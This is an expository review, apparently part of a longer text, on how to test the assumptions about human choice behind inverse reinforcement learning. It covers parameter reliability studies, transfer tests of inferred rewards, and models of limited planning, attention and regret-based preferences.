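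The excuse is sometimes correct. Palmeri designed two experiments on how people sort new items into categories, using a model in which people compare each item with remembered examples. Some common patterns in the answers contradicted the predictions, but Palmeri had derived those predictions from a version of the model that does not learn. In tens of thousands of simulations, a version that learns produced the patterns for most parameter values. The results therefore ruled out the simplification of ignoring learning, but not the idea that people compare items with remembered examples.

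A model's predictions can be wrong because the simulation leaves out part of the experiment. In *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood*, Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman simulated a task in which people earn more with each pump of a balloon but lose the money if it pops. Their first simulations predicted up to 200 pumps per balloon, whereas the person in their data never went beyond about ten, because they had simulated people's decisions but not the popping. A balloon that pops with probability 0.1 at each pump survives 30 pumps only 4% of the time, and the predictions became reasonable once the simulations included popping.

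Researchers can answer the objection by changing the auxiliary assumptions themselves. Take the person who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Suppose they choose the $110 in 27% of the first kind of choice and 78% of the second. With exponential discounting and softmax noise, the two figures should lie on the same side of 50%. The researcher then varies three things:

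- *The noise rule.* Normally distributed noise and occasional guessing also leave the better option ahead, so the failure survives. In other tasks the noise rule matters more. Palminteri and colleagues describe a study in which people judged sequences of 2 to 16 images. Noise added at the final choice predicted equally variable answers at every length, while noise added to each step of the reasoning predicted more variable answers for longer sequences, as in the human data.

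- *Beliefs.* Suppose the person doesn't discount at all but thinks that any promised payment has a 15% chance of never arriving. The $110 tomorrow is then worth $93.50, less than $100 in hand. A month away, both payments carry the same risk and the $110 is better. With β = 0.15 per dollar, this reproduces both percentages, so the failure does not survive.

- *The learning rule.* The person may have learned during the session that delayed payments are a nuisance to collect, and the offers of immediate money may have come last. If so, the reversal should disappear when the researcher mixes the two kinds of question.

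The second change requires a new choice between $100 tomorrow and $110 the day after. Both are now promises, so the distrustful person should again take the larger amount 78% of the time. Someone who discounts by 1/(1 + d) should usually take the $100, because it is worth $50 to them and the $110 is worth only about $37. If people take the $100, simple distrust cannot reconcile their choices with exponential discounting. A more elaborate belief could, such as the belief that payments mostly go missing between the first day and the second, but the researcher can ask about that or test it too.

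Three noise rules, three sets of beliefs and three learning rules give 27 versions to fit and simulate. If all 27 fail, that counts mainly against the assumption they share. One version may succeed by luck, so a successful version should work for most parameter values, as Palmeri's did, and correctly predict a new result.

### How wrong is too wrong

A different objection, which is correct, is that all models of people are false, so enough data will contradict any of them. If a model predicts a choice 73% of the time and people make it 74% of the time, about 12,000 choices give expected odds of 20 to 1 against the model. Luo and colleagues had more than a million trials. Wilson and Collins accept that no model is perfect and say there is no rule of thumb for when one is good enough.

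The researcher therefore needs to set a margin in advance, the largest error that would be acceptable for the intended use. An error of one percentage point will rarely change which of two snacks an adviser recommends. In IRL, though, a small error in predicted choices can come with a large error in the inferred reward, so the margin should apply to errors in whatever the reward will be used for. If the whole interval of plausible errors lies inside the margin, the assumption is good enough for that use. If the whole interval lies outside, the data contradict the assumption by enough to matter for that use. If the interval crosses the margin, the question stays open.

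The equivalence margin has to be narrow enough to exclude differences that matter. Binz and colleagues tested whether simulated players in the slot-machine task earned the same as people, within 3 points. The averages were 54.12 and 52.78, respectively, and the test was significant, which supported equivalence. But the standard deviation among people was only 2.90, so even a person who outscored about five in six participants would have counted as equivalent to the average participant.

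### Four verdicts

The researcher can rule out the last verdict in this table before recruiting participants by simulating the models in the planned task. The other three verdicts depend on the human data.

| Verdict | What the researcher finds | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | In free simulation, the assumption misses a pattern chosen in advance by more than the margin, under every reasonable noise rule, belief and learning rule | Stop using the assumption where that pattern matters | Exponential discounting, if preferences still reverse when both payments are promises and the questions are mixed |
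| Outperformed but not contradicted | A rival or a network predicts held-out choices better, but the assumption still reproduces the chosen patterns within the margin | Keep it for uses that depend on those patterns, and study the choices it predicts badly | The simple model of random exploration, which networks outpredict without removing the extra noise in long games |
| Not distinguishable | The assumption and a rival both reproduce the patterns, and either could have produced the difference in fit | Rely only on conclusions that hold under both, and collect more choices or more informative ones | A lead of 0.5 points for hyperbolic discounting with delays of 5 and 10 days |
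| Untestable with this design | The assumption can fit every possible result, or its rivals can match all its predictions | Restrict the reward or change the task, because no result would count either way | Boltzmann rationality with a free reward for every action in every state, or discount curves tested at a single delay |

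## Whether estimates hold on another day or in another task

An assumption about choice can pass all the checks described so far in one session of one task and still fail a week later. Parameter recovery does not detect this, because each simulated person keeps the same parameter values throughout, whereas real people practise, get bored and change their minds. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, describe an earlier study in which fitting identified parameters well from simulated choices but not from real ones.

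Someone who only wants to describe one experiment may not mind if the estimates change on another day or in another task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires more stable estimates, because researchers infer a reward to predict what a person will do, or would want, in situations where nobody has watched them choose.

### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

Test-retest reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same people the same values on two occasions. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people:

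ICC = variance between people / total variance

Suppose four people do the same task twice, two weeks apart, and fitting gives these values of β:

| Person | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

The standard calculation splits the variance into 2.00 for differences between people, 0.42 for the general rise between sessions and 0.33 for everything else. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the general rise and gives 2.00 / 2.33, or 0.86. The absolute-agreement version includes it and gives 2.00 / 2.75, or 0.73. Consistency is enough for ranking people, but an IRL method that reuses last month's β to calculate today's choice probabilities needs absolute agreement.

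Like the recovery correlation, the ICC is lower in a group of similar people. If the variance between people were 0.5 instead of 2, the consistency ICC would fall to 0.60.

Small samples make the ICC uncertain. Williams and colleagues ran simulations based on data from 150 people who learned which of two symbols paid more often while the better symbol kept switching. For the parameters of their learning model, a typical study needed 68 people to estimate the variance between people with reasonable precision, but reliability studies often have about 30.

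### What estimation error does to a retest

Even people who never change will not have an ICC of 1, because each session adds new estimation error. If that error is equally large in both sessions, then

observed correlation = true correlation × SD(true)² / (SD(true)² + SE²)

With 100 choices, the standard error of β was 0.23 in the earlier example. In a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the last factor is 0.83, which is the correlation expected between sessions if each person's true β stays the same. If the true values correlate at 0.8 between sessions, the estimates will correlate at about 0.66. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimates would correlate at only 0.16 even if each person's true β stayed the same.

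The correlation between sessions can be no higher than the square of the recovery correlation. A recovery correlation of 0.7, which some researchers accept as good, therefore limits the correlation between sessions to 0.49.

Researchers can allow for estimation error by fitting both sessions in one joint model that includes the true correlation between sessions as a parameter. This shows how stable the underlying trait is, but it does much less to improve the estimate for one person from one session, which is all an adviser would usually have.

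### Five tasks, two weeks apart

Pike and colleagues ran all of these checks on popular tasks from computational psychiatry. They had 548 people in the UK complete five online tasks and seven questionnaires about mental health, and 115 of them repeated the tasks 14 days later. In the tasks, people

- chose among four doors whose chances of gain and loss drifted
- accepted or refused mental effort for points
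- explored safe and risky slot machines
- chose between gambles and certain amounts
- judged which way dots were moving when one direction paid more often.

The researchers fitted five models to each task and kept the one with the best score on a version of BIC.

Recovery was good or excellent for every parameter except sensitivity to reward in the dot task, where r was 0.459. By the rule above, that parameter's correlation between sessions could not exceed about 0.21. The reported recovery for the slot-machine task was perfect (r = 1.0) because its model has an exact solution. This figure probably excludes the noise in people's choices, since the softmax estimate of β has a standard error even though it also has an exact formula.

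Reliability averaged 0.426 with separate fits to the two sessions, which is only fair on the paper's own scale, and 0.635 with joint models. Three of the four parameters in the dot task had a reliability of zero with every method. If the average covers all 18 parameters, the other 15 averaged about 0.76 in the joint models, so the abstract's "good-to-excellent" is a reasonable description of those 15.

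Parameters with similar names mostly did not agree across tasks. Only those that act like an inverse temperature were correlated, with an absolute value of at most 0.227. A joint model raised the strongest correlation to 0.345, which still means the two parameters share only 12% of their variance. Grouping parameters by what they are supposed to measure described the retest data no better than grouping them by task, and neither grouping fitted well.

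Links with symptoms were weaker still, with correlations of about 0.1. People with more anxiety and low mood were slightly less sensitive to reward in the effort task. A similar link between low motivation and reward sensitivity in the dot task disappeared in the joint model, and no link from a wider search remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pike and colleagues point out that a questionnaire covers weeks or years, while each task takes at most half an hour.

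They also suggest that researchers consider reliability when choosing among models. This is sensible when the model will serve as a clinical measure, but riskier when it will be used to test an assumption, because a wrong model can give very reliable estimates. In the earlier example, a side bias made a person with β = 3 look like someone with β = 2.2. If that bias is the same every week, the model will underestimate β by the same amount each time, and its estimates can still be reliable.

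### Twelve weeks of sessions

Two sessions cannot show whether a difference between them is a trend or a fluctuation. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, therefore followed 90 people who did seven tasks every week for 12 weeks and answered questions about their mood. They described each parameter in week t as

baseline + P · (1 − t⁻ᵇ) + V · vₜ + A · aₜ + noise

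The second term is practice, which has a large effect at first and then levels off. The next two terms cover how positive (vₜ) and how excited (aₜ) the person felt that week.

The ICCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. The ICC was 0.93 for the discount rate and 0.95 for attitude to risk, but only 0.49 for the weight people gave to the difference in value between two slot machines. The first two results are encouraging for IRL because those parameters are the closest to what people want.

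Practice still affected almost every parameter. Over the weeks, people discounted later payments less and chose between sooner and later payments more consistently. The ICCs stayed high because people differed from each other much more than each person changed over time. But an IRL method that keeps β fixed would wrongly attribute the increase in consistency to stronger desire.

Mood affected three parameters, all related to how random people's choices were, though not always in the same direction. People in a better mood chose more randomly between payments but gave fewer random responses in a task about when to press a key.

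Schurr and colleagues simulated 90 people whose parameters never changed, to separate real change from estimation error. The ICCs were nearly perfect, so they concluded that the lower values in real people came from real change. The near-perfect values partly reflect the fitting method, which pulled each person's weekly estimates towards that person's own average. Without this feature, most of the ICCs for real people fell below 0.5. The simulated people also followed the model exactly, whereas in real people, distraction or fatigue that the model leaves out could look like a change in a parameter.

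The later sessions also revealed a wrong assumption in an established model of the key-pressing task. The model fitted the first week's data adequately, but it could not explain how well people learned to avoid losses over the whole study. Schurr and colleagues fixed this by assuming that people treat "nothing happened" as a reward when the alternative was a loss. A researcher who had stopped after one session would probably have kept the original model.

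### One person, three learning rates

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in a single session, so the differences they found cannot be due to weeks passing between tasks.

| Task | Feedback | Learning rate after good outcomes | After bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
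| Match butterflies to flowers | Correct answers pay 70% of the time | 0.22 | 0 (by assumption) |
| Find the box with the coin | The correct box pays 75% of the time and sometimes swaps | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learn which of three keys goes with each picture | Always accurate | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Average learning rates differed more between tasks than individual people's rates did within a task. People's rankings on learning rate carried over only slightly from one task to another. After adjusting for age, a person's learning rate from good outcomes in the butterfly task weakly predicted their rate in each of the other two tasks, but rates in the box and picture tasks did not predict each other.

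Eckstein and colleagues checked whether poor measurement could explain this by simulating people who kept the same parameters in all three tasks. Fitting the simulated data recovered this consistency, and for most parameters and pairs of tasks, the correlations in real people were significantly lower than in the simulated people.

"Learning rate" may also mean different things in the two models. The picture task's model had a separate working memory, while the butterfly task's model did not, so its learning rate could partly reflect remembering the answer. Consistent with this, people with higher learning rates in the butterfly task tended to have a larger working memory capacity in the picture task. And if Collins is right that the slow process in the picture task is habit, the 0.07 does not measure learning from rewards.

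### When a parameter should change

A parameter may differ between tasks because people sensibly adapt to each one. Eckstein and colleagues noticed that the learning rates followed what each task demanded. When the boxes can swap, an empty box is evidence that they may have done so. With a learning rate of 0.62, one empty box lowers a value of 0.75 to 0.29, and the person soon tries the other box. Learning that quickly would hurt performance in the butterfly task, where 30% of correct answers earn nothing.

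Saying that a parameter changes with the task can excuse any result unless the researcher states beforehand how it should change. The researcher can compare three versions of the model: one value per person for all tasks, a separate value for each task, and a value that follows a stated rule. The second version will fit well but predicts nothing about a new task. The third predicts a specific value, which new data can contradict. Suppose the log odds of the learning rate rise in a straight line with the number of swaps per 100 trials. If someone's learning rate is 0.1 with no swaps and 0.3 with two, it should be about 0.62 with four.

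*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* compared the first two versions. Its 279 participants decided whether to fight an imaginary robber and whether to repair an imaginary factory machine. Each attempt had a cost and an unknown chance of success. A model in which people started both tasks with the same belief about their chances fitted better than one in which they started each task with a separate belief.

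This shows that a belief can carry over between tasks with different stories. But the two tasks had the same range of success rates and similar stakes, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that differ as much as Eckstein's did. A model with one shared belief also has fewer parameters than a model with two, which favors it in model comparison if the two beliefs differ too little to detect.

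### A transfer test for an inferred reward

In IRL, the learning rate or β may change with the setting, but the reward should not. The earlier section on identifiability used this assumption as a restriction. A researcher can test it by estimating the reward in one environment, then holding that estimate fixed to predict the same person's choices in another.

Suppose a train is on time 90% of the time and a bus 70%, and a commuter takes the train on 73% of days. The log odds of taking the train are then about 1. With β = 1, the commuter may value arriving on time at 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, or may just like trains and value a train ride 1 more than a bus ride. Engineering works then reduce the train's punctuality to 50%.

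| What the commuter values | Takes the train before | Takes the train after |
|---|---|---|
| Only arriving on time (worth 5) | 73% | 27% |
| Only the train itself (worth 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Both (2.5 for punctuality, 0.5 for the train) | 73% | 50% |

The researcher cannot tell these rewards apart using data from before the works, however many days the data cover. Afterwards, about seven choices give expected odds of 20 to 1 between the first two rewards. A model that learned no reward and only copied the commuter's habits would also predict 73%, so the "likes trains" reward predicts no better than copying.

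The full test has six steps:

1. Choose environments with the same outcomes but different ways of reaching them, and simulate the assumption and its rivals to check that they predict different choices in the new environment.
2. Estimate the reward and β from the person's choices in the first environment.
3. Freeze both, and use the assumed choice rule to calculate choice probabilities in the new environment. The person has to know how it works, so the researcher should explain it or let them practise.
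4. Score these predictions by the log probability they give to the person's actual choices.
5. Score three other models on the same choices: one that copies behaviour without a reward, one that uses another person's reward, and one fitted directly to part of the data from the new environment.
6. Return to the first environment at the end, to check that the person's choices there have not changed.

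If the frozen reward predicts no better than copying, the test gives no evidence that the inferred reward adds anything. If another person's reward predicts equally well, the estimate captures nothing specific to this person. The direct fit shows roughly how well a better estimate could have predicted.

Researchers have used several of these comparisons outside IRL. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* used a model fitted to each person's choices in one experiment to predict their choices in a second. The predictions had the right pattern but were less accurate than those of a model fitted directly to the second experiment.

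Higashi and Li (2026), in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, studied 81 people who did a two-step and a three-step decision task. They fitted a reward-learning model to each person in one task, froze its parameters and predicted that person's choices in the other. A neural network that summarised each person's behaviour predicted significantly better in both directions. But the network had trained on other people's choices in both tasks so, unlike the reward-learning model, it could learn how behaviour usually changes between them. When they predicted each person's choices from someone else's summary, the predictions got worse the more the two summaries differed.

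A smaller change is to keep the options and pair them differently. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, people learned about eight symbols in four fixed pairs. A win gave 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others, and each symbol won either 75% or 25% of the time. The researchers then rearranged the symbols into new pairs. Suppose a new pair combines the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, with the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. Someone who learned each symbol's average value will choose the first, while someone who learned only which symbol was better in each pair will choose the second. An IRL method that assumes fixed values would mispredict the second person's choices.

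A failed transfer test is not always evidence against the choice rule, because the first environment may not have determined the reward, as in the commuter example. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reward learned in one environment transfers only to environments that depend on the parts of the reward revealed in the first. It is therefore safer to estimate the reward in two or more environments and test it in another. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee transfer even if some of the reward remains unknown.

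Villin and colleagues also give a method for choosing the environments. It tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But it assumes that the person follows causal entropy maximisation with a known β, so a researcher testing that assumption should also simulate people who violate it before relying on the chosen environments.

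A transfer test needs more than new data from the same environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted IRL models to the behaviour of people who crossed a simulated road or overtook cars on a simulated highway, then tested the models on held-out traffic scenarios. The scenarios were new, but the rules of the road and the effects of each action were the same, so a model that had only learned to copy people could also do well.

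## Tests of inverse reinforcement learning assumptions on people

According to a 2021 study cited by Skalse and Abate, human behaviour differs detectably from the behaviour that standard IRL models generate. At least one standard assumption must therefore be false, but the overall difference doesn't show which. Researchers have since compared particular assumptions with explicit alternatives, though not always on human data.

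### Full-horizon planning

Standard IRL assumes that people take every later step into account. Kim and colleagues compared this assumption with the alternative that the number of steps people look ahead depends on the situation. In one game, 52 people played 5,803 rounds in which they had 30 seconds to cross roads with moving cars. In the other, 47 people played 4,089 rounds in which they overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The researchers held out 8 of the 40 shared street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing.

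The standard method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), learns a reward that separates a person's actions from those of a simulated player, while training that player to earn the reward. The rival method trains four simulated players on one shared reward. Each counts rewards directly over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 in the street game and from 12 to 24 on the highway, where a step lasts 0.2 seconds. A separate network then learns from the person's actions how much weight to give each player in each situation.

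| Model | Correct predictions, street | Correct predictions, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, full horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One player with a fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, weights fixed within a round | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Four depths, weights depend on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Network that copies actions without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |
| Always predicting the most common action | about 0.41 | 0.794 |

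On the highway, people did nothing on 79.4% of the held-out steps, so always predicting "nothing" was more accurate than every model that learned a reward.

Most of the highway gain did not depend on changing depth with the situation. In one training run, standard AIRL predicted 62.4% of actions correctly. Giving the four players equal weights everywhere raised this to 68.8%, and letting the weights depend on the situation raised it to 72.0%. Averaging several separately trained networks often improves predictions, whatever the networks represent. Mixing four full-horizon players in the same way would be a good control, but none of the baselines does this.

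The models differ far more in the probability they assign to people's actions. In the street game, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 15.7 for standard AIRL and 1.58 for the state-dependent model. Guessing evenly among the five actions scores 1.61. Standard AIRL scored so badly because it assigned almost no probability to many actions that people took.

This is mainly a problem with the noise rule. If we give standard AIRL's most probable action in each situation a probability of 0.55 and divide the rest equally among the other four actions, the model's score improves from 15.7 to 1.31. The same correction, with a probability of 0.65, improves the state-dependent model's score from 1.58 to 1.14, so the difference between the models shrinks from 14.1 to 0.17.

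The simulated players are also less short-sighted than their depths suggest, because each one adds a learned estimate of the value beyond the steps it counts. In the earlier choice between 4 points now and 10 at the next step, a player who counts only one step would still wait if this estimate included the 10. Kim and colleagues show that with exact estimates, the training signal would on average be the same at every depth. The players differ because they learn their estimates from limited experience. The study therefore does not directly test whether people ignore distant rewards.

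The best evidence against standard AIRL comes from free simulation. People crossed successfully in 52% of the held-out rounds, compared with 79% for standard AIRL's simulated players and 60% for the state-dependent model's. A simulated player with a fixed depth of five steps succeeded in 62%, so most of the improvement over standard AIRL did not require depth to vary. On the highway, the two main models were about equally bad at matching how often each person overtook every car, with average errors of about 12 percentage points.

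Standard AIRL could play too well for reasons other than planning depth. People need time to react and were told to hold a key down rather than tap it, so they may keep moving briefly after a car appears. The models' description of the situation does not include the previous action. All versions of AIRL also added fixed end-of-round bonuses and penalties to the learned reward. Someone who minds collisions less than those penalties imply would take more risks than the simulated player, even if they planned over the full horizon.

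Kim and colleagues tested recovery of only the weights, holding the four players fixed. Refitting recovered people's ranking on how much their depth changes near a vehicle, with a correlation of 0.90 in the street game and 0.72 to 0.84 on the highway. The correlation was lower, at 0.59, for how much depth varies across situations in general. Simulated people who used the same mix of depths everywhere still had a median fitted variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for those whose mix varied.

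This affects the reported link with anxiety. More anxious people seemed to vary their depth less, with a correlation of −0.295 (p = 0.033). But simulated people whose mix of depths never varied produced a correlation of −0.24 after refitting. Kim and colleagues accept that the link could come from differences in which depths people use overall. They also note that noise that changes only near vehicles could look like a change in depth.

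The study did not test model recovery by simulating full-horizon planners with slow reactions and fitting both models to the simulated data. Without that test, the results show that standard AIRL, as trained in the study, describes these people poorly, but not that the full horizon is the reason.

Route choices on Google Maps also don't establish how far ahead people plan. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which IRL with a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as IRL with an unlimited one. A short horizon may predict routes well even if drivers consider the whole journey, because most of what matters for the next turn may lie within ten steps.

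### Unlimited attention

IRL usually assumes that people plan with everything relevant in view. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, propose a rival in which a driver first selects some objects to notice and then plans as if the others did not exist. The model chooses among sets of objects by a softmax. A set scores higher if it leads to a better plan, and loses 1 point for every object in it. For a single object, this gives

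log odds of noticing = gain in the plan's value − 1 + λ

Here λ is the driver's bias towards noticing that kind of object. Suppose that noticing an ice patch would improve the plan by 8. A driver without a bias has log odds of 7 of noticing the ice, and almost always does. With λ = −10, the log odds are −3, and the driver notices it about 5% of the time.

The formula also shows when behaviour can reveal the bias. Suppose that overlooking a parked car would cost 100. For any λ between −50 and 50, the log odds of noticing it are at least 49, so the driver practically always notices it and λ cannot be inferred from the choices. Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern in a recovery test with 1,000 simulated drivers who made 125 trips each. The estimates were accurate for biases about ice and traffic cones, but worse for parked cars.

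They then asked whether IRL could explain an attention-limited driver's behavior as the result of unusual wants. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice but not cones. They gave the IRL model the true rewards and let the fit add a bonus for driving over ice between cones and adjust the discount factor, the inverse temperature and a rate of random actions. The attention-limited driver visited two ice patches about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver mostly visited only the first, behaved more noisily and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

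This result covers only a small family of rewards. As shown earlier, a reward function with a free value for every action in every state can reproduce any set of action probabilities. In this task, it would also match how often the driver visits each ice patch.

Even a free reward would not capture the correlation between visits. Suppose that a driver overlooks the ice on half of all trips and crosses two patches, and on the other half notices it and avoids both. The driver crosses each patch on 50% of trips, and both on 50%. A softmax driver with the same probability of crossing each patch, choosing independently, would cross both on only 25% of trips. The correlation could therefore be evidence against even a free reward, as long as the state does not include whether the driver crossed the first patch. A driver whose mood varies from day to day could produce the same correlation, so the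 researcher would need another manipulation. For example, making the ice easier to see should change the behaviour of someone who overlooks it, but not of someone who doesn't mind slipping.

The study tested only simulated drivers, so it did not measure any person's attention. Its second experiment used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The surrounding cars followed their recorded movements, while a trained program drove the car being studied. The experiment tested 215 versions of this simulated driver, and 80 short trips by each, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to recover their attentional biases reliably.

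Banerjee and colleagues call validation on human behaviour an important next step. They also assumed that the driver's reward was known. In IRL it is unknown, so someone who drives over ice may have overlooked it or may not mind the risk. Their results give good reason to include limited attention as a serious rival explanation in a human experiment, but provide no evidence about how often it causes IRL to infer the wrong reward in practice.

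### Judging by summed reward or by regret

Researchers can also infer rewards from comparisons. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. The usual assumption is that the choice depends on the sum of the rewards within each segment:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σr₂ − Σr₁))

Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. For a single action, the shortfall is the negative of the optimal advantage:

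A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s)

V⋆(s) is the value of the best action in state s, so A⋆ is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The regret model uses the same logistic formula with A⋆ in place of r.

Suppose a walker loses 1 point per step until reaching a destination. In one segment they take two steps towards it, and in a second they take two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50/50 choice. The second segment ends four steps further from the destination than the first and has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time. If the regret model is right, about five such comparisons give expected odds of 20 to 1 in its favour over the usual model.

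Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described human comparisons better than the usual summed-reward model and led to better learned rewards. They also found that the change in a situation's value over a segment carries information about people's preferences that summed reward does not fully capture. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) adds that, in theory, unlimited comparisons can identify the reward under the regret model but not under the summed-reward model.

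This is good evidence against summed reward alone, but weaker evidence that people judge by regret. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the sum of the advantages over a segment is

ΣA⋆ = Σr + V⋆(end) − V⋆(start)

Someone who adds up the rewards and then considers how much the situation has improved will make exactly the same choices as someone who judges by regret, so no number of participants in the walking example would be enough to tell them apart.

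Choices with uncertain outcomes can distinguish the regret model from one in which people add up the rewards and consider how the situation has changed. Suppose a player can take 5 points for certain or a 90% chance of 10. In one segment the player gambles and gets nothing, and in the other they take the 5. Gambling is worth 9 points on average, so it has no regret, while taking the 5 has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the segment with the unlucky gamble 98% of the time. If nothing follows either segment, the other model predicts that they will prefer the segment with the 5 points 99% of the time. A human test of regret should include cases like this and check that people know the odds.

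The 2023 follow-up covers the case where human comparisons depend on regret but researchers assume that they depend on summed reward. The researchers then learn the optimal advantage function and mistake it for the reward function. In the original environment, this mistake doesn't change which actions are best, because the best actions have an advantage of 0 at every step and all others have a negative advantage.

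The mistake can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a driver loses 1 point per minute and can choose between a left-hand road that takes 2 minutes and a right-hand road that takes 5. Turning left has an advantage of 0, turning right has an advantage of −3, and driving on along either road has an advantage of 0. If roadworks later lengthen the left-hand road to 20 minutes, turning right becomes better under the true reward. A system that treats the old advantages as rewards will still turn left, because they don't include the loss of 1 point per minute.

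### Which errors leave the reward usable

A false assumption may do no harm if the inferred reward still leads to the right decisions. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate call an error harmless if the inferred reward ranks every policy in the same order as the true one. They prove that two rewards agree on this ranking exactly when one can turn into the other through three kinds of change:

- potential shaping, described earlier
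- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average.

For example, if a train is on time 90% of the time, an extra 1 point when it is on time and a loss of 9 points when it is late cancel out on average.

Skalse and Abate then prove which differences between people and the assumed model are harmless. A difference is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the assumed model would predict for some reward with the same ranking as their true one. This condition is very narrow. They prove that causal entropy maximisation, for instance, tolerates only a wrong value of λ, the weight on randomness. The weight may differ between reward functions, so a person may be more careful overall when pursuing one goal than another. But the guarantee does not cover someone who is careful in some situations and careless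 in others under the same reward.

A reward that ranks policies wrongly might still be nearly right, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are. Their measure removes the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking, scales what is left to length 1 and takes half the distance between the results. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. They describe this as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while orthogonal rewards, at 90 degrees, have a distance of 0.71.

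The earlier station example shows how a tiny error can do this. Suppose the commuter gains 900 on arrival and loses 1,000 on leaving, amounts that cancel at a discount factor of 0.90. The commuter then behaves identically to someone who is indifferent to stations, so a researcher who assumes 0.91 would infer the same reward for both. But if a system plans with 0.91, each visit is worth −10 points under the commuter's true reward and 0 under the indifferent person's. The inferred reward must therefore be wrong for at least one of them, and larger cancelling amounts make the error larger.

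The same can happen with a small error in the transition function. If the extra points for the train are 100 for arriving on time and −900 for arriving late, they average zero if the train is on time 90% of the time and −10 if it is on time 89% of the time.

Both examples need very large rewards that almost cancel. If the station term is only 4.5 on arrival and −5 on leaving, changing the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.91 leaves a difference of 0.05. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. Limiting the size of rewards, or requiring them to depend only on payment, can therefore make an assumption easier to test and small errors in it less harmful.

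They also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, guarantees a good inferred reward when the observed choice probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose one person values tea 0.01 more than coffee and another values coffee 0.01 more than tea. With β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Mistaking one person's reward for the other's produces a distance of 1, the largest possible, but a person given the wrong drink loses only 0.01. The distance does not show the size of this loss because the measure removes the scale of the rewards.

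### When a small model error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure error in the behavioural model with D, the divergence used to measure evidence per choice in the section on design. They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible squared distance between rewards.

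This person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but is more likely to choose the exact actions that were observed. If the data contain a steering angle of 12.347 degrees, for example, the person is unusually likely to choose that angle but not 12.346 or 12.348. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice. The result rules out a general guarantee but gives little reason to expect large errors from ordinary human biases.

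They also prove a positive result under a condition called strong log-concavity. For each action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error is then at most

(2 / c) · average D between the person and the assumed model

If the difference in value between two options lies between −2 and 2, and β = 1, then c is about 0.105 under the softmax rule. When the true difference is 1, the model predicts that a person will pick the better option 73% of the time. If they pick it only 66% of the time because of an unmodelled bias, D is about 0.012, and the bound puts the typical error in the inferred difference below 0.48. The actual error with unlimited data is 0.34.

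The bound becomes much weaker if the difference could be anywhere between −5 and 5. At those extremes the person almost never makes a mistake, so c falls to 0.0066 and the bound on the typical error rises to 1.9. The guarantee therefore weakens in the same situations where recovery of β fails.

Log-concavity requires that once an action has become less likely as a reward increases, it cannot become more likely again as the reward increases further. Someone who foresees their own temptation may violate this. As they come to like biscuits more, they might choose not to buy them less and less often, but then more often again once they like them so much that they stop keeping any at home. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that also violates the condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

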